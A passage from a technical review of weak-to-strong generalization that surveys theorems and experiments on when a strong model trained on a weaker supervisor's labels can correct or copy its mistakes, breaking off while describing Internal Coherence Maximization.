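Students beat their teachers in practice partly because exact imitation takes a lot of data to learn. If describing a small language model's mistakes took a million bits, a student starting with no knowledge of them would need roughly 1.4 million labels before exact imitation became the better explanation, though it can learn the most common mistakes much sooner. The chess students in the original study had 50,000 labels. A forum essay, also titled *Weak-To-Strong Generalization*, compares this to emulators for old video games, which need far more powerful hardware than the consoles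 they imitate. A student that can't model its teacher's mistakes has to treat them mostly as noise.

A version of the identification argument also applies to every training method. Two situations can have the same questions and weak labels but different correct answers. In the first, the teacher is wrong about 20% of the questions, while in the second it is always right because the rule it follows happens to be the correct one. A method that has only the questions and labels must produce the same student in both. On the questions whose correct answers differ, any answer the student gives is wrong in at least one situation, so its two error rates add up to at least 20%. If it recovers the whole gap in the first situation, it gets a fifth of the questions wrong in the second.

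Changing the loss function cannot solve this. The student needs information from another source that makes the second situation unlikely, and pretraining is the obvious candidate. A model that already represents the correct rule, and can learn to apply it more easily than the teacher's, is more likely to learn it. The ceiling therefore depends on the student's prior knowledge as well as on the labels.

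### The misfit theorem

A student can also beat its teacher because it is unable to reproduce some of the teacher's errors. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a precise statement about models that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth, and misfit as the average squared difference between the student and its teacher. Their theorem is

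student error ≤ teacher error − misfit

If the teacher's error is 0.20 and the misfit is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

The theorem rests on three assumptions besides the squared loss. First, the set of functions the student can learn must be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the set is also in it. This holds when researchers freeze a pretrained network and train only a linear final layer. Second, the set must contain the true function. Third, training must find the function in the set that is closest to the teacher, though the theorem assumes nothing about the teacher itself.

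The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. Each function is a point, and the average squared difference between two functions is the squared distance between them. The student is the point in the convex set nearest to the teacher, and the truth is another point in the same set. The angle at the student, between the directions to the teacher and the truth, can't be less than 90 degrees, because otherwise moving the student towards the truth would bring it closer to the teacher. The squared distance from teacher to truth is therefore at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

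When the student trains only a linear layer, with no restriction on its weights, the set is flat and the angle is 90 degrees. The inequality becomes an equation, and the student's error in the example is exactly 0.15. A student trained on true labels would have no error, because the truth is in the set, so PGR measured in squared error is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 0.25. The guaranteed improvement is now also the largest possible. The student can represent the other three quarters of the teacher's error, and more labels from the same teacher would not remove it.

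Charikar and colleagues tested the theorem on 100 artificial tasks, and the gain closely matched the misfit. They also tried three sets of molecular data, using small transformers to supervise a much larger one. On Lipop, which concerns how readily molecules dissolve in fat, the student's error exceeded "teacher error minus misfit" by 0.04 to 0.17 with all eight teachers. This is consistent with the theory, because a second theorem covers cases where the student can't represent the truth exactly and labels are limited, and it adds extra error terms to the bound. One of these terms grows with the square root of the best available student's error. If that error is 0.01, the term is about 0.1, ignoring constants, and could cancel the whole guaranteed gain in the example.

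Misfit, the student's disagreement with its teacher, is a sign of improvement only when the student's representation is good enough for it to learn the true function. In another experiment, Charikar and colleagues gave both networks much less pretraining data, and the larger one, the student, ended up with the worse representation of the task. The misfit then matched how much worse the student was than its teacher.

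The theorem does not cover yes-or-no questions, which most weak-to-strong experiments use. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* extended the approach to other losses.

### When neighbouring examples correct the teacher

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a different reason why a student might not copy its teacher's mistakes in classification. The teacher is a crude rule for film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise gives no label.

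A student that only counts words can match every label by putting all its weight on these two words, but it then learns nothing about the remaining reviews. A student that starts from a good representation of sentences tends to treat a review and its paraphrases alike. Suppose a favourable review mentions a horrible villain and the teacher marks it as negative. Some paraphrases of that review will use "incredible" and get the correct label. To copy the mistake, the student would have to contradict those labels or treat near-identical reviews differently.

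Two conditions make this exact. The student must be robust, which means it gives an example and its neighbours the same answer. The data must also have a property called expansion: any sizeable group of correctly labelled examples on which the student is right must have enough neighbours among the mislabelled ones. A number c measures how many. If the group makes up a share s of the correctly labelled examples, its neighbours must make up more than c × s of the mislabelled ones. For a student that is robust everywhere, and does not disagree with the weak labels too often, the theorem then gives

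student error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

where α is the teacher's error rate. The bound applies separately to each class, and only to examples the teacher labelled.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan estimated these quantities on IMDb reviews, using language models to write the paraphrases. The table shows the worst of five training runs, with values from a tighter version of the theorem.

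| Reviews the teacher labelled | Teacher error | Estimated c | Disagreement with weak labels | Bound on student error | Student error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.11 | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net corrections on positive ones. This difference fits the theory, since c was much lower for positive reviews. But the result comes from only one dataset and one teacher, and the search used to estimate c could have missed groups with fewer neighbours.

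A similar theorem covers the reviews that the teacher left unlabelled. It requires groups of unlabelled reviews to have enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled reviews. The student's error on unlabelled reviews was 0.16 for negative ones and 0.29 for positive ones, below the theorem's bounds of 0.37 and 0.33. Random guessing would give an error of 0.5.

These conditions suggest that a ceiling would arise in practice when the student doesn't treat mislabelled examples as similar to correctly labelled ones, because it then can't use the correct labels to override the wrong ones. For example, if the teacher misses sarcasm, and every paraphrase of a sarcastic review is also sarcastic, then all the neighbours of a mislabelled review are mislabelled too. In that case c is zero, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the student will outperform the teacher.

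### Disagreement and calibration

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, bound the student's error from both sides. They use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another that is closely related to cross-entropy. Their first theorem is

|student error − teacher error| ≤ C × √disagreement

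where C is a positive constant and disagreement is the average divergence between the teacher's and the student's predictions. A student that differs little from its teacher can't be much better or much worse. To double the largest possible gain, the disagreement has to quadruple.

Naive fine-tuning reduces the student's disagreement with the teacher, which lowers the most the student could gain. Yao, Yang and colleagues conclude that the training objective probably limits the improvement. But the theorem does not set a fixed ceiling, because a perfect student, which would disagree with the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong, would also satisfy it.

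Their second theorem concerns calibration. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers it gives a probability of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. The theorem is

|student calibration error − teacher calibration error| ≤ 2√(1 − e^(−disagreement))

on a scale from 0 to 2. With a disagreement of 0.01, the two calibration errors can differ by at most 0.2. As the disagreement shrinks to zero, the student takes on its teacher's calibration error along with its mistakes.

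Calibration matters because weak labels in these experiments are often probabilities. If a teacher outputs 0.95 instead of 0.55 when it is guessing, the student has no signal to put less weight on that label. Several of the best methods also use the teacher's confidence to choose or correct labels, so poor calibration would directly make them less effective.

Yao, Yang and colleagues tested how well small GPT-2 and Pythia models could predict which of two replies people had judged more harmless. Students did better with more capable teachers, but as the teacher became larger, the students' calibration error first fell and then rose. The researchers take this as a sign of a trade-off between the teacher's calibration and how closely the student follows the teacher.

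### A limit set by the square of the teacher's error

None of the results so far sets a lower limit on the student's error based only on the teacher's error. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves one for random feature networks, a simple kind of neural network with a fixed, random first layer and a trained second layer. The student has many more first-layer units than the teacher, which has few. Neither is pretrained, so a student can outperform its teacher through size alone.

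The teacher trains on unlimited correct data, so all its error comes from its small size. The student starts by outputting zero for every input, then trains on the teacher's outputs. If training goes on long enough, the student reproduces the teacher, so training has to stop early for the student to do better than the teacher.

Errors are squared errors, scaled so that a model that always outputs zero has an error of 1. If T is the teacher's error, then at every stopping time

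student error ≥ ¼ × (√(1 + 3T) − √(1 − T))² ≥ ¾ × T²

A student trained from zero learns the teacher's function piece by piece, and at any moment it has learned some fraction of each piece, between 0 and 1. This keeps the student inside a sphere whose diameter runs from the zero function to the teacher. The sphere's centre is ½√(1 + 3T) away from the truth, and its radius is ½√(1 − T). The student can get no closer to the truth than the difference between these two lengths, and squaring that difference gives the bound.

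The argument requires that the student start at zero and approach the teacher in this way, and that scaling all the teacher's outputs up or down would not reduce the teacher's error. It does not require random features. A limit of the same order, with a smaller constant, also holds for bootstrapping.

The next table shows what the bound allows. The last column assumes a strong ceiling with no error, the case in which the limit could most easily explain a shortfall.

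| Teacher error | Lowest possible student error | Highest possible PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.99 |
| 0.10 | 0.009 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The limit still allows a high PGR when the teacher is reasonably good. With a teacher error of 0.10, the student's error can fall to about 0.01, close to the square of 0.10, which gives a PGR of about 0.9. If an experiment with such a teacher finds a PGR of 0.1, this limit cannot be the reason. The limit would hold PGR down to 0.1 only if the teacher were barely better than useless, with an error of 0.99.

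In reward modelling, where naive fine-tuning recovered about a tenth of the gap, the teachers were poor. Accuracies ranged from roughly 60% to 72%, and guessing would score 50%. As a rough check, suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling 72%, each with constant, well-calibrated confidence. If the correct answers are +1 and −1, the teacher's squared error is 0.96 and the ceiling's is 0.81. Under the formula, the student's error could be as low as 0.78, which is below the ceiling's. So even with teachers this weak, the limit would not stop a student from recovering the whole gap.

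### When a student reaches the limit

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out when a student reaches the lower bound, since the bound alone doesn't show that any student can. Their teacher and student are the same kind as in the previous study, with an infinitely wide student. They describe the function to be learned by its degree, which measures its complexity. For example, a degree-two pattern depends on products of two inputs, and a degree-four pattern on products of four. A teacher needs more units to learn a higher-degree function.

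If the data have d dimensions, a teacher with many more than d² units can learn a degree-two pattern. Ignoring constants, a teacher with d³ units has an error of about 1/d, and a student that stops training at the right time has an error of about 1/d². For d = 100, the teacher's error is about 0.01 and the student's is about 0.0001. The student reaches the quadratic limit because its error is about the square of the teacher's.

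The improvement comes from the student learning simple patterns first and complex ones much later. The teacher's errors show up mostly as spurious patterns more complex than the target, so for a while the student has learned the target and few of the errors. If training stops before then, the student hasn't learned the target, and if it stops much later, the student has also copied the teacher's errors.

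Oliveira and Paquette then consider targets that mix two degrees, where the results are less favourable. In one example, the target is mostly degree two, with a small degree-four part whose share is proportional to 1/d. A teacher with d³ units learns the degree-two part and almost none of the degree-four part, so its error is about 1/d. The best possible student has about the same error, because the degree-four part is missing from the labels. Early stopping can reduce the teacher's errors on the degree-two part, but the student still can't learn the degree-four part.

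In another example, the teacher has d⁵ units and can learn both parts, but the best time to stop training the student differs between them. By the time the student has learned the small degree-four part, it has also copied some of the teacher's errors. The teacher's error is about 1/d³, so the quadratic limit would be 1/d⁶, but the best student only gets down to about 1/d⁵.

The first mixed example explains low recovery much better than the quadratic limit does. If 90% of the teacher's error comes from something it could not represent, a student of this kind removes at most the other 10%. Its PGR therefore stays at or below about 0.1, even with a perfect ceiling. A small language model that misses sarcasm altogether might be this kind of teacher.

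To get these results, Oliveira and Paquette replace the random network with simpler formulas for its average behaviour. They have not proved this approximation for their networks, but the formulas closely matched their simulations at 8, 16 and 28 dimensions.

In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in linear regression. They split the student's error into a mismatch between the teacher's and student's features, noise passed on from the teacher's training, and error from the student's own training. The student improves on its teacher by filtering out the teacher's noise, which comes from training on a limited sample and so is closer to random error than to a consistent misunderstanding.

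### Which assumptions fail for language models

Language models break several assumptions behind the quadratic limit, most importantly that the student starts at zero. With a pretrained student, the sphere in the proof runs from the student's actual starting point to the teacher, and the truth may lie close to the sphere or even inside it. A student that already does the task perfectly needs no training, so its error is zero however bad the teacher is. The missing degree-four pattern would not be a problem either if the student had learned it in pretraining. The theorem limits only what a student can get from its teacher's labels, not the abilities it already has.

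The measure of error also matters, because the theorem concerns squared error while most experiments count correct answers. Suppose the right answers are +1 and −1, and a student always outputs 0.01 or −0.01 with the correct sign. Its squared error is 0.98, almost as bad as always outputting zero, but it gets every question right. A student can therefore have nearly the worst squared error in the table and still have a PGR of 1 when performance is measured by accuracy.

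This helps explain how Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable weak-to-strong generalization via benign overfitting*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion about very poor teachers. They study classification with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples. As their problem grows, the teacher's labels become almost as uninformative as random guesses. Depending on the setting, the student either succeeds anyway or guesses too, so a teacher close to chance does not prove that recovery is impossible.

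Most of these theories also keep the model's features fixed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes the whole network. Wu, Zhang and colleagues defend this simplification by citing earlier work in which a model with fixed features approximately described the fine-tuning of language models. If that is right, the misfit theorem may apply to ordinary fine-tuning better than the quadratic limit does, because it holds wherever the student starts, though it would still require that the student can represent the true function. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, do let the student learn its own features, but their student is a two-layer image network, far simpler than a language model.

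Even where the assumptions hold, a theorem about fitting labels does not bound every method. The misfit theorem describes the student closest to the teacher, and the quadratic limit describes a student moving from zero to the teacher. Neither result covers the confidence loss, which rewards the student for disagreeing with some labels, or the consistency probe, which uses the weak labels mainly to decide which of two answers is better. On the original language tasks, the confidence loss raised PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the same labels, so any ceiling those labels impose must be higher than naive fine-tuning suggests.

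### Whether better methods could get around the limit

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* examines whether the limit comes from the methods or from the available information. In its mathematical setup, the strong model has learned several concepts in pretraining, each of which would lead it to answer a question differently. The new task requires a different mix of these concepts, which the strong model has to infer from biased weak labels.

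Two common methods fail in this model, even with unlimited data. One trains the student on the weak labels together with data from its own pretraining. Both sources are biased for the new task, and in general no combination of them cancels the two biases. The other method, label refinement, shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples and has it produce new labels. The strong model infers from the examples which concept the task calls for, but it sometimes infers the wrong one, and those mistakes end up in the refined labels.

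Suppose a task calls for the first of two concepts 90% of the time. If the strong model recognises either concept correctly 80% of the time, it will use the first concept for 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of its answers. More examples of the same kind will not change this figure.

However, someone who knew how often the model confuses the two concepts could recover the correct share by subtracting 0.2 from 0.74 and dividing by 0.6, which gives 0.9. Statisticians call this deconvolution. *Limitations of refinement methods* proves that a procedure based on it converges on the truth by combining the weak labels with the strong model's own knowledge, neither of which is enough alone. In this setting, the two common methods failed to use information that was available.

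That result supports the immature-methods view more than the ceiling view, but it comes from a favourable case. The procedure relies on knowing the mathematical form of the strong model's answers under each concept, and its inventors describe it as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. Their own test on grade-school mathematics shows only that current methods fall short. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned no mathematical reasoning from the weak models' solutions, and refined solutions were less useful than those from a more capable model.

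Deconvolution also fails if the confusion is bad enough. If the strong model recognised each concept only 50% of the time, it would use the first concept for half of its answers whatever the correct share was, so the correct share could not be recovered from those answers. Nor can any method distinguish the two situations with identical labels without using the student's prior knowledge. A real ceiling for all methods therefore exists only if the weak labels and the student's prior knowledge lack the same information. No theorem shows how often this happens with language models, because it depends on what a particular model learned in pretraining.

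## Whether the student copies its teacher's mistakes

Weak labels contain right and wrong answers, and a student recovers more of the gap if it can learn from the right ones without repeating the wrong ones. The three explanations of the shortfall predict different patterns of copying. If students copy systematic errors under every training method, weak supervision limits how much of the gap they can recover. If better training can stop the copying, current methods are immature. If the amount of copying depends mostly on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes, experiments with small models as teachers are a poor guide to human supervision unless people make similar mistakes.

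### What a copied mistake costs

Suppose a teacher answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and its student agrees with 90% of the teacher's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The student is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong answer, so it scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%. If the ceiling is 90%, the student's PGR is 0.25. If it agreed with only 40% of the wrong answers, it would score 81%, for a PGR of 0.55.

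Both versions of the student also lose 7 points by rejecting some of the teacher's right answers. The first gains 12 points by correcting the teacher's mistakes, for a net gain of 5, and the second gains 18, for a net gain of 11. Making a student more willing to disagree therefore helps only if the extra disagreements correct more answers than they spoil.

The student can give the same wrong answers as its teacher without copying them, because the same questions may be hard for both. The ceiling model isn't trained on the weak labels, but it still gets 10% of the questions wrong. On a yes-or-no task, its answer matches the teacher's whenever both are wrong. The clearest sign of copying is a question that the teacher and student both get wrong but the ceiling model gets right.

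*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* separately reports students' accuracy on test questions that the teacher got wrong and the ceiling model got right. The students answered 71.9% of these questions correctly and repeated the teacher's mistake on the other 28.1%. The experiments used 15 of the original language tasks and 12 pairs of models, with teachers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. The students trained with the confidence loss, which rewards a student for keeping to its own predictions.

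When the teacher was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the students gave the teacher's answer 42.2% of the time. They gave it less often when the two models disagreed and the teacher was wrong, so they were not copying indiscriminately.

The average scores can be used to estimate how much copying lowered the students' accuracy. Teachers scored 79.2%, students 82.5% and ceiling models 86.3%, for a PGR of 0.46. The teacher, the ceiling model or both were right on 89.2% of questions, so the ceiling model alone was right on about 10%. If students copied the teacher's mistakes on 28.1% of those, they lost about 2.8 points. Without that loss they would have scored about 85.3%, for a PGR of 0.86. This estimate is rough because it multiplies averages taken over different tasks, but it suggests that copied mistakes explain much of the shortfall in these experiments.

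### Copying in the original experiments

Burns and colleagues had already found signs of copying in 2023. In reward modelling, when the gap between student and teacher was small, the student's accuracy on the ground truth usually kept rising throughout training. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to fall well before the end of training. These students were overfitting to general patterns in their teacher's labels, including its mistakes, rather than memorising examples, since they saw each comparison only once.

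On the language tasks, stopping a student at its best point in training gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training it to the end, but finding that point requires the correct answers. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked, which doesn't require them, left PGR 10 points below the best. For the widest gaps between teacher and student, this shortfall was about 15 points with naive fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss. These figures probably overstate slightly how much overfitting lowers PGR, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high partly by chance.

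Burns and colleagues also measured how often the student and teacher gave the same answer. With naive fine-tuning, the student and teacher often agreed on noticeably more questions than the teacher got right, which can only happen if the student repeats some of the teacher's mistakes. The first student in the example above agrees with its teacher on 81% of all questions. The teacher is right on only 70%, so the student must repeat the teacher's wrong answer on at least 11% of all questions.

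The confidence loss reduced agreement mainly on the teacher's mistakes. In a few of its most successful cases, the student's answers matched the correct answers more often than they matched the teacher's labels, which it had trained on. The second student in the example does the same, with 81% accuracy and 75% agreement. The drop in copied mistakes supports the immature-methods view.

Larger students agreed with their teachers' errors less often than smaller students did, even though a larger model has more capacity to reproduce whatever it trains on. Burns and colleagues found the same trend when they measured cross-entropy instead of counting answers, and it did not depend on early stopping. They suggested that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least with limited data. Earlier research on distillation, in which one model trains to reproduce another's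 outputs, had found a similar difficulty even when the student had enough capacity to match its teacher.

The result fits the higher PGRs of larger students on the language tasks, but it does not show that their resistance to copying would last with many more labels. In a simplified model by Yao and colleagues, it has a limit. The student starts near the truth thanks to pretraining, and each training step uses a new example. If D is the student's distance from the truth, training pulls it closer with a strength of at least μD, while the bias in the weak labels pushes it away with a strength of at most φ. The proof guarantees progress only while

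μD > φ

With μ = 0.5 and φ = 0.1, the guarantee ends at a distance of 0.2. More labels from the same teacher would not change that, because they have the same bias. Burns and colleagues observed that accuracy in reward modelling fell rather than merely stalling.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

To test whether the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues compared a small model's labels with several other sets that were exactly as accurate. They made each of the other sets by flipping some of the correct answers: at random, on the longest questions, on the shortest ones, on those where the ceiling model was least confident, or on those it had answered correctly with most confidence.

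PGR varied greatly between these sets, although each contained the same number of wrong answers. Students trained on the small model's labels often improved at first and then began to learn its errors. Students learned the errors much faster when they were on the longest questions, because "give the wrong answer if the question is long" is a very simple rule. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training, because the errors had no pattern to learn.

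A second experiment combined random and systematic errors, using the SciQ classifiers whose student could reproduce anything its teacher did. When the researchers added random errors to the teacher's labels, the student still reached about the teacher's original accuracy, correcting the random errors but keeping the systematic ones.

The ceiling view predicts this for naive fine-tuning, since nothing in such labels distinguishes a consistent mistake from a correct rule. But the strength of the effect depended on how easily the student could learn the errors, which also gives some support to the poor-analogy view. A PGR measured with one kind of teacher may not hold for another kind that is equally accurate.

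### Mistakes that follow the background

Real data often contain spurious correlations, patterns that lead a teacher to make consistent mistakes. A teacher that has mostly seen waterbirds photographed over water may learn to classify birds by the background, and will then mislabel mainly waterbirds on land. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies how spurious correlations affect weak-to-strong training. It varies the share of examples that break them, such as waterbirds on land, both in the teacher's training data and in the data the teacher labels for the student.

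Their mathematical model is a linear regression. With unlimited weak labels, and a teacher and student that represent backgrounds in unrelated ways, the errors are proportional to

teacher: p + (t − ℓ)² × M

student: 1 + (u − ℓ)² × M

Here ℓ, u and t are the shares of pattern-breaking examples in the teacher's training data, the student's training data and the test data. M measures how different the two groups look to the teacher, and p is one more than the number of background features the teacher uses.

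With p = 2, M = 25, a balanced test set (t = 0.5) and a teacher trained with ℓ = 0.4, the teacher's error is 2.25. If the student's data have the same share of examples that break the pattern as the teacher's, the student's error is 1. If only 10% of the student's examples break the pattern, its error is 3.25, so it does worse than its teacher however many labels it gets. The teacher's average error is smallest on a mix of backgrounds like the one it trained on, just as a fitted line is most reliable near the middle of its data.

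Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with pretrained vision models on four image datasets. When the teacher had trained on balanced data, students gained more if their own data were closer to balanced. When the teacher had trained on biased data, students whose data had the same bias beat it on all four datasets, and the gain shrank as the students' data became more balanced. Balanced data are a standard remedy for spurious correlations, but with a biased teacher they probably gave the student more of the examples that the teacher labels badly.

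Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage by training each student a second time. They kept only the examples on which the student was most confident and used a loss that punishes disagreement with the weak label less severely:

loss = (1 − s^q) ÷ q

where s is the probability the student gives to the weak label. When s is 0.01, ordinary cross-entropy gives a loss of 4.6, while this formula gives 1.8 with q = 0.5. A student that confidently rejects a wrong label is therefore under less pressure to accept it.

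The second round of training improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of imbalance. The table shows the mean relative improvement in accuracy over ordinary weak-to-strong training, so its figures are not comparable with PGRs. The worst group is the one on which the model is least accurate, and ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

| Dataset | Misleading pattern | Average accuracy | Worst group |
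|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird and background | +7.0% | +21.1% |
| BFFHQ | Age and gender | +4.3% | +3.8% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog, and indoor or outdoor scene | +7.5% | +7.7% |
| ImageNet-9 | Object and background | +11.7% | – |

Better training can thus reduce copying even when the errors are systematic, and this method works without identifying which examples break the pattern. But when the teacher was biased, the method worked partly by keeping some of the teacher's likely mistakes out of the second round, since the examples on which the student was confident included fewer that broke the pattern. On Waterbirds with a biased teacher, using all the examples instead of the confident ones lowered average accuracy by 4.8 points, while going back to cross-entropy lowered it by only 1.0.

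Trust functions also work by leaving out likely mistakes, using the teacher's internal activations to predict whether each label is correct. Uzunoğlu and colleagues point out that weak labels can also omit features of the task that the teacher cannot represent. Removing wrong labels does not supply this information, so a student could stop copying its teacher's mistakes altogether and still perform below its ceiling.

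### Choosing a teacher by its errors

If a student filters out some errors and keeps others, the most accurate teacher may not be the best one to learn from. Li and Cai prove this for students that train only a linear layer on fixed features, with squared error as the measure. In the simplest case,

student error = error with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent

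Suppose the student could learn the task perfectly from correct labels, so its error comes entirely from the teacher. If the teacher has an error of 5 but the student can represent only 1 unit of that error, the student ends up with an error of 1. A more accurate teacher, with an error of 3, would produce a worse student if the student could represent all of that error, because the student would then end up with an error of 3.

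In a simulation, Li and Cai compared teachers' accuracy with their value to the student. The rank correlation was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all possible directions, but only 0.34 when they were more structured. All their experiments were synthetic, and they do not establish how often accuracy predicts a teacher's value this poorly with real models.

The weak labels alone may not be enough to show which teacher to choose. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two different ground truths are consistent with the same labels and the same trained students. Under one, a student trained on the first teacher's labels has a higher error than the teacher (4.25 versus 3.25), while under the other its error is lower (8.25 versus 11.25). A limited number of correct answers is enough to choose well, and in their model the number needed depends on how the candidate students differ, not on how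 many features the student has.

With real language models, similarity between mistakes gives some indication of what a student will gain. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* introduces a measure that corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

On yes-or-no questions, two models that are each right 90% of the time and make unrelated errors would agree on 82% of answers. If they agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to their answers.

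The researchers measured similarity between teacher and student before weak-to-strong training and found a correlation of −0.85 with the student's later improvement. Students tended to gain more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. After controlling for the difference in accuracy between teacher and student, the correlation was only −0.35. Similarity therefore still helps predict improvement, but much less than it appears to before accounting for accuracy. These are also only correlations. To show that similarity causes smaller gains, researchers would have to make one model's mistakes less similar to another's without making it less capable.

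*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* also compares 130 language models and finds that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even when they come from different developers. If that continues, it will be harder to find an AI teacher whose mistakes a strong student can recognise.

Using several teachers does not necessarily help. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine language models as judges. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula then gives the number of independent judges the panel is worth:

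9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote would keep all 51 mistakes, and a student would be trained on them as unanimous labels. Li and Cai's analysis implies the same, because disagreement between supervisors can't reveal an error they all share.

### What to expect of human mistakes

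Slips of attention in human labels are close to random, and one annotator's quirks should matter less when many people label the data. A student is more likely to copy mistakes that most people make, because those are systematic.

Suppose annotators are right 70% of the time, with 10 points of random error and 20 points of shared error. A student that corrects every random error and copies every shared one scores 80%. If the ceiling is 90%, its PGR is 0.5. If all 30 points of error were shared, the same student would have a PGR of 0, even though the labels would be just as accurate. Knowing how accurate human labels are is therefore not enough to predict how much of the gap a student will recover.

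Asking a weak supervisor the same question several times can expose a guess, but a supervisor with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* describes methods that query the supervisor repeatedly and give less weight to uncertain answers. It lists annotators' biases and differences in expertise among the problems these methods may not handle.

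A student would probably find some human biases easy to learn because they follow simple rules. People sometimes favour longer texts, for example, or options in a particular position. In the synthetic experiments by Burns and colleagues, students learned errors tied to length especially quickly, although those were errors on long questions, not a preference for longer replies. A student might have more trouble predicting human mistakes with complicated causes, and so be less likely to repeat them. Whether a reviewer notices a subtle bug, for instance, may depend on the reviewer's experience and tiredness. Future models may find human errors easier to copy because they have learned so much about people in pretraining.

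None of these studies measured how often a student repeats a human mistake that its ceiling model avoids. Researchers could measure this on any task with known answers by training copies of one strong model on equally accurate sets of human labels, a small model's labels and randomly corrupted labels, then comparing how many mistakes each copy repeats. If students copied people's mistakes more than small models' mistakes, existing PGRs would overestimate how much of the gap students recover under human supervision. Researchers would need to repeat the comparison across a wide range of dataset sizes, since students may copy more mistakes as they see more labels.

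## Whether the strong model already knows the task

A student can correct its teacher's mistakes only if it has better information than the teacher's labels. If fine-tuning works by eliciting what the model already knows, recovery should depend on how salient, or readily available, the relevant concept is inside the model before fine-tuning. If the student falls short even though the concept is salient, the training method is probably the cause. Better use of the same labels may not help when the concept is barely available or absent.

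### Probes and prompts in the original study

In 2023, Burns and colleagues used linear probes to test for salience. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. If it can separate right answers from wrong ones, the model already represents the difference in a fairly accessible form. Burns and colleagues trained probes on the final layer of activations and averaged the results over some of their language tasks.

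A probe trained on ground truth reached 72% accuracy on the pretrained model, while fine-tuning the whole model on ground truth reached 82%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on ground truth. This probe reached 78%, which is 60% of the way from the first result to the second.

Both probes learned from correct labels, so the extra six points came from the fine-tuning on weak labels. The second probe was also noticeably more accurate than the answers of naively fine-tuned students. Weak training had apparently made the right concept easier for a probe to read inside the model, even where the model's outputs were still wrong. For example, a student whose teacher counts positive words might learn to represent more clearly whether a reviewer liked a film, but still give positive words too much weight in its answer. A probe trained on correct labels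 can remove that extra weight.

This suggests that naive fine-tuning leaves some of the student's knowledge unused. It doesn't show how to use that knowledge without correct labels, because the probe needed them to find the right direction in the activations. Burns and colleagues proposed fine-tuning on weak labels first and then searching for the concept with simpler probe-based methods, but EleutherAI's later attempts with probes did not reliably improve results.

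Prompting also indicates what a model knows, because it doesn't change the model. On seven language tasks, Burns and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompts containing either no examples or five correctly labelled ones. Prompting worked poorly for most model sizes. For the largest models, though, five examples were competitive with fine-tuning on many tasks, so those models evidently needed little help to apply what they knew.

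Accuracy was still lower when the five labels in the prompt came from a weak supervisor than when they were correct, and it rose with the quality of the supervisor. For the largest students, prompting with weak labels matched or beat naive fine-tuning, though fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than both. Pretraining leakage may have inflated these prompting scores.

### Labels from the model alone

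If a model already knows a task, it might not need a supervisor's labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tested this ten months before Anthropic's study of automated researchers. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a dataset itself and then fine-tunes the model on those labels. It searches for a set of labels with a high score:

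score = α × predictability − contradictions

Predictability is the sum of the log-probabilities that the model assigns to each label given all the other labelled examples. Contradictions are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, and α sets the balance between the two terms. Suppose the examples are solutions to arithmetic problems. If the labels mark the correct solutions as true, the model can infer each label from the others, because correctness is a rule it has already learned. If the labels are random, they fit no rule the model has learned, so predictability is low.

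Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually.

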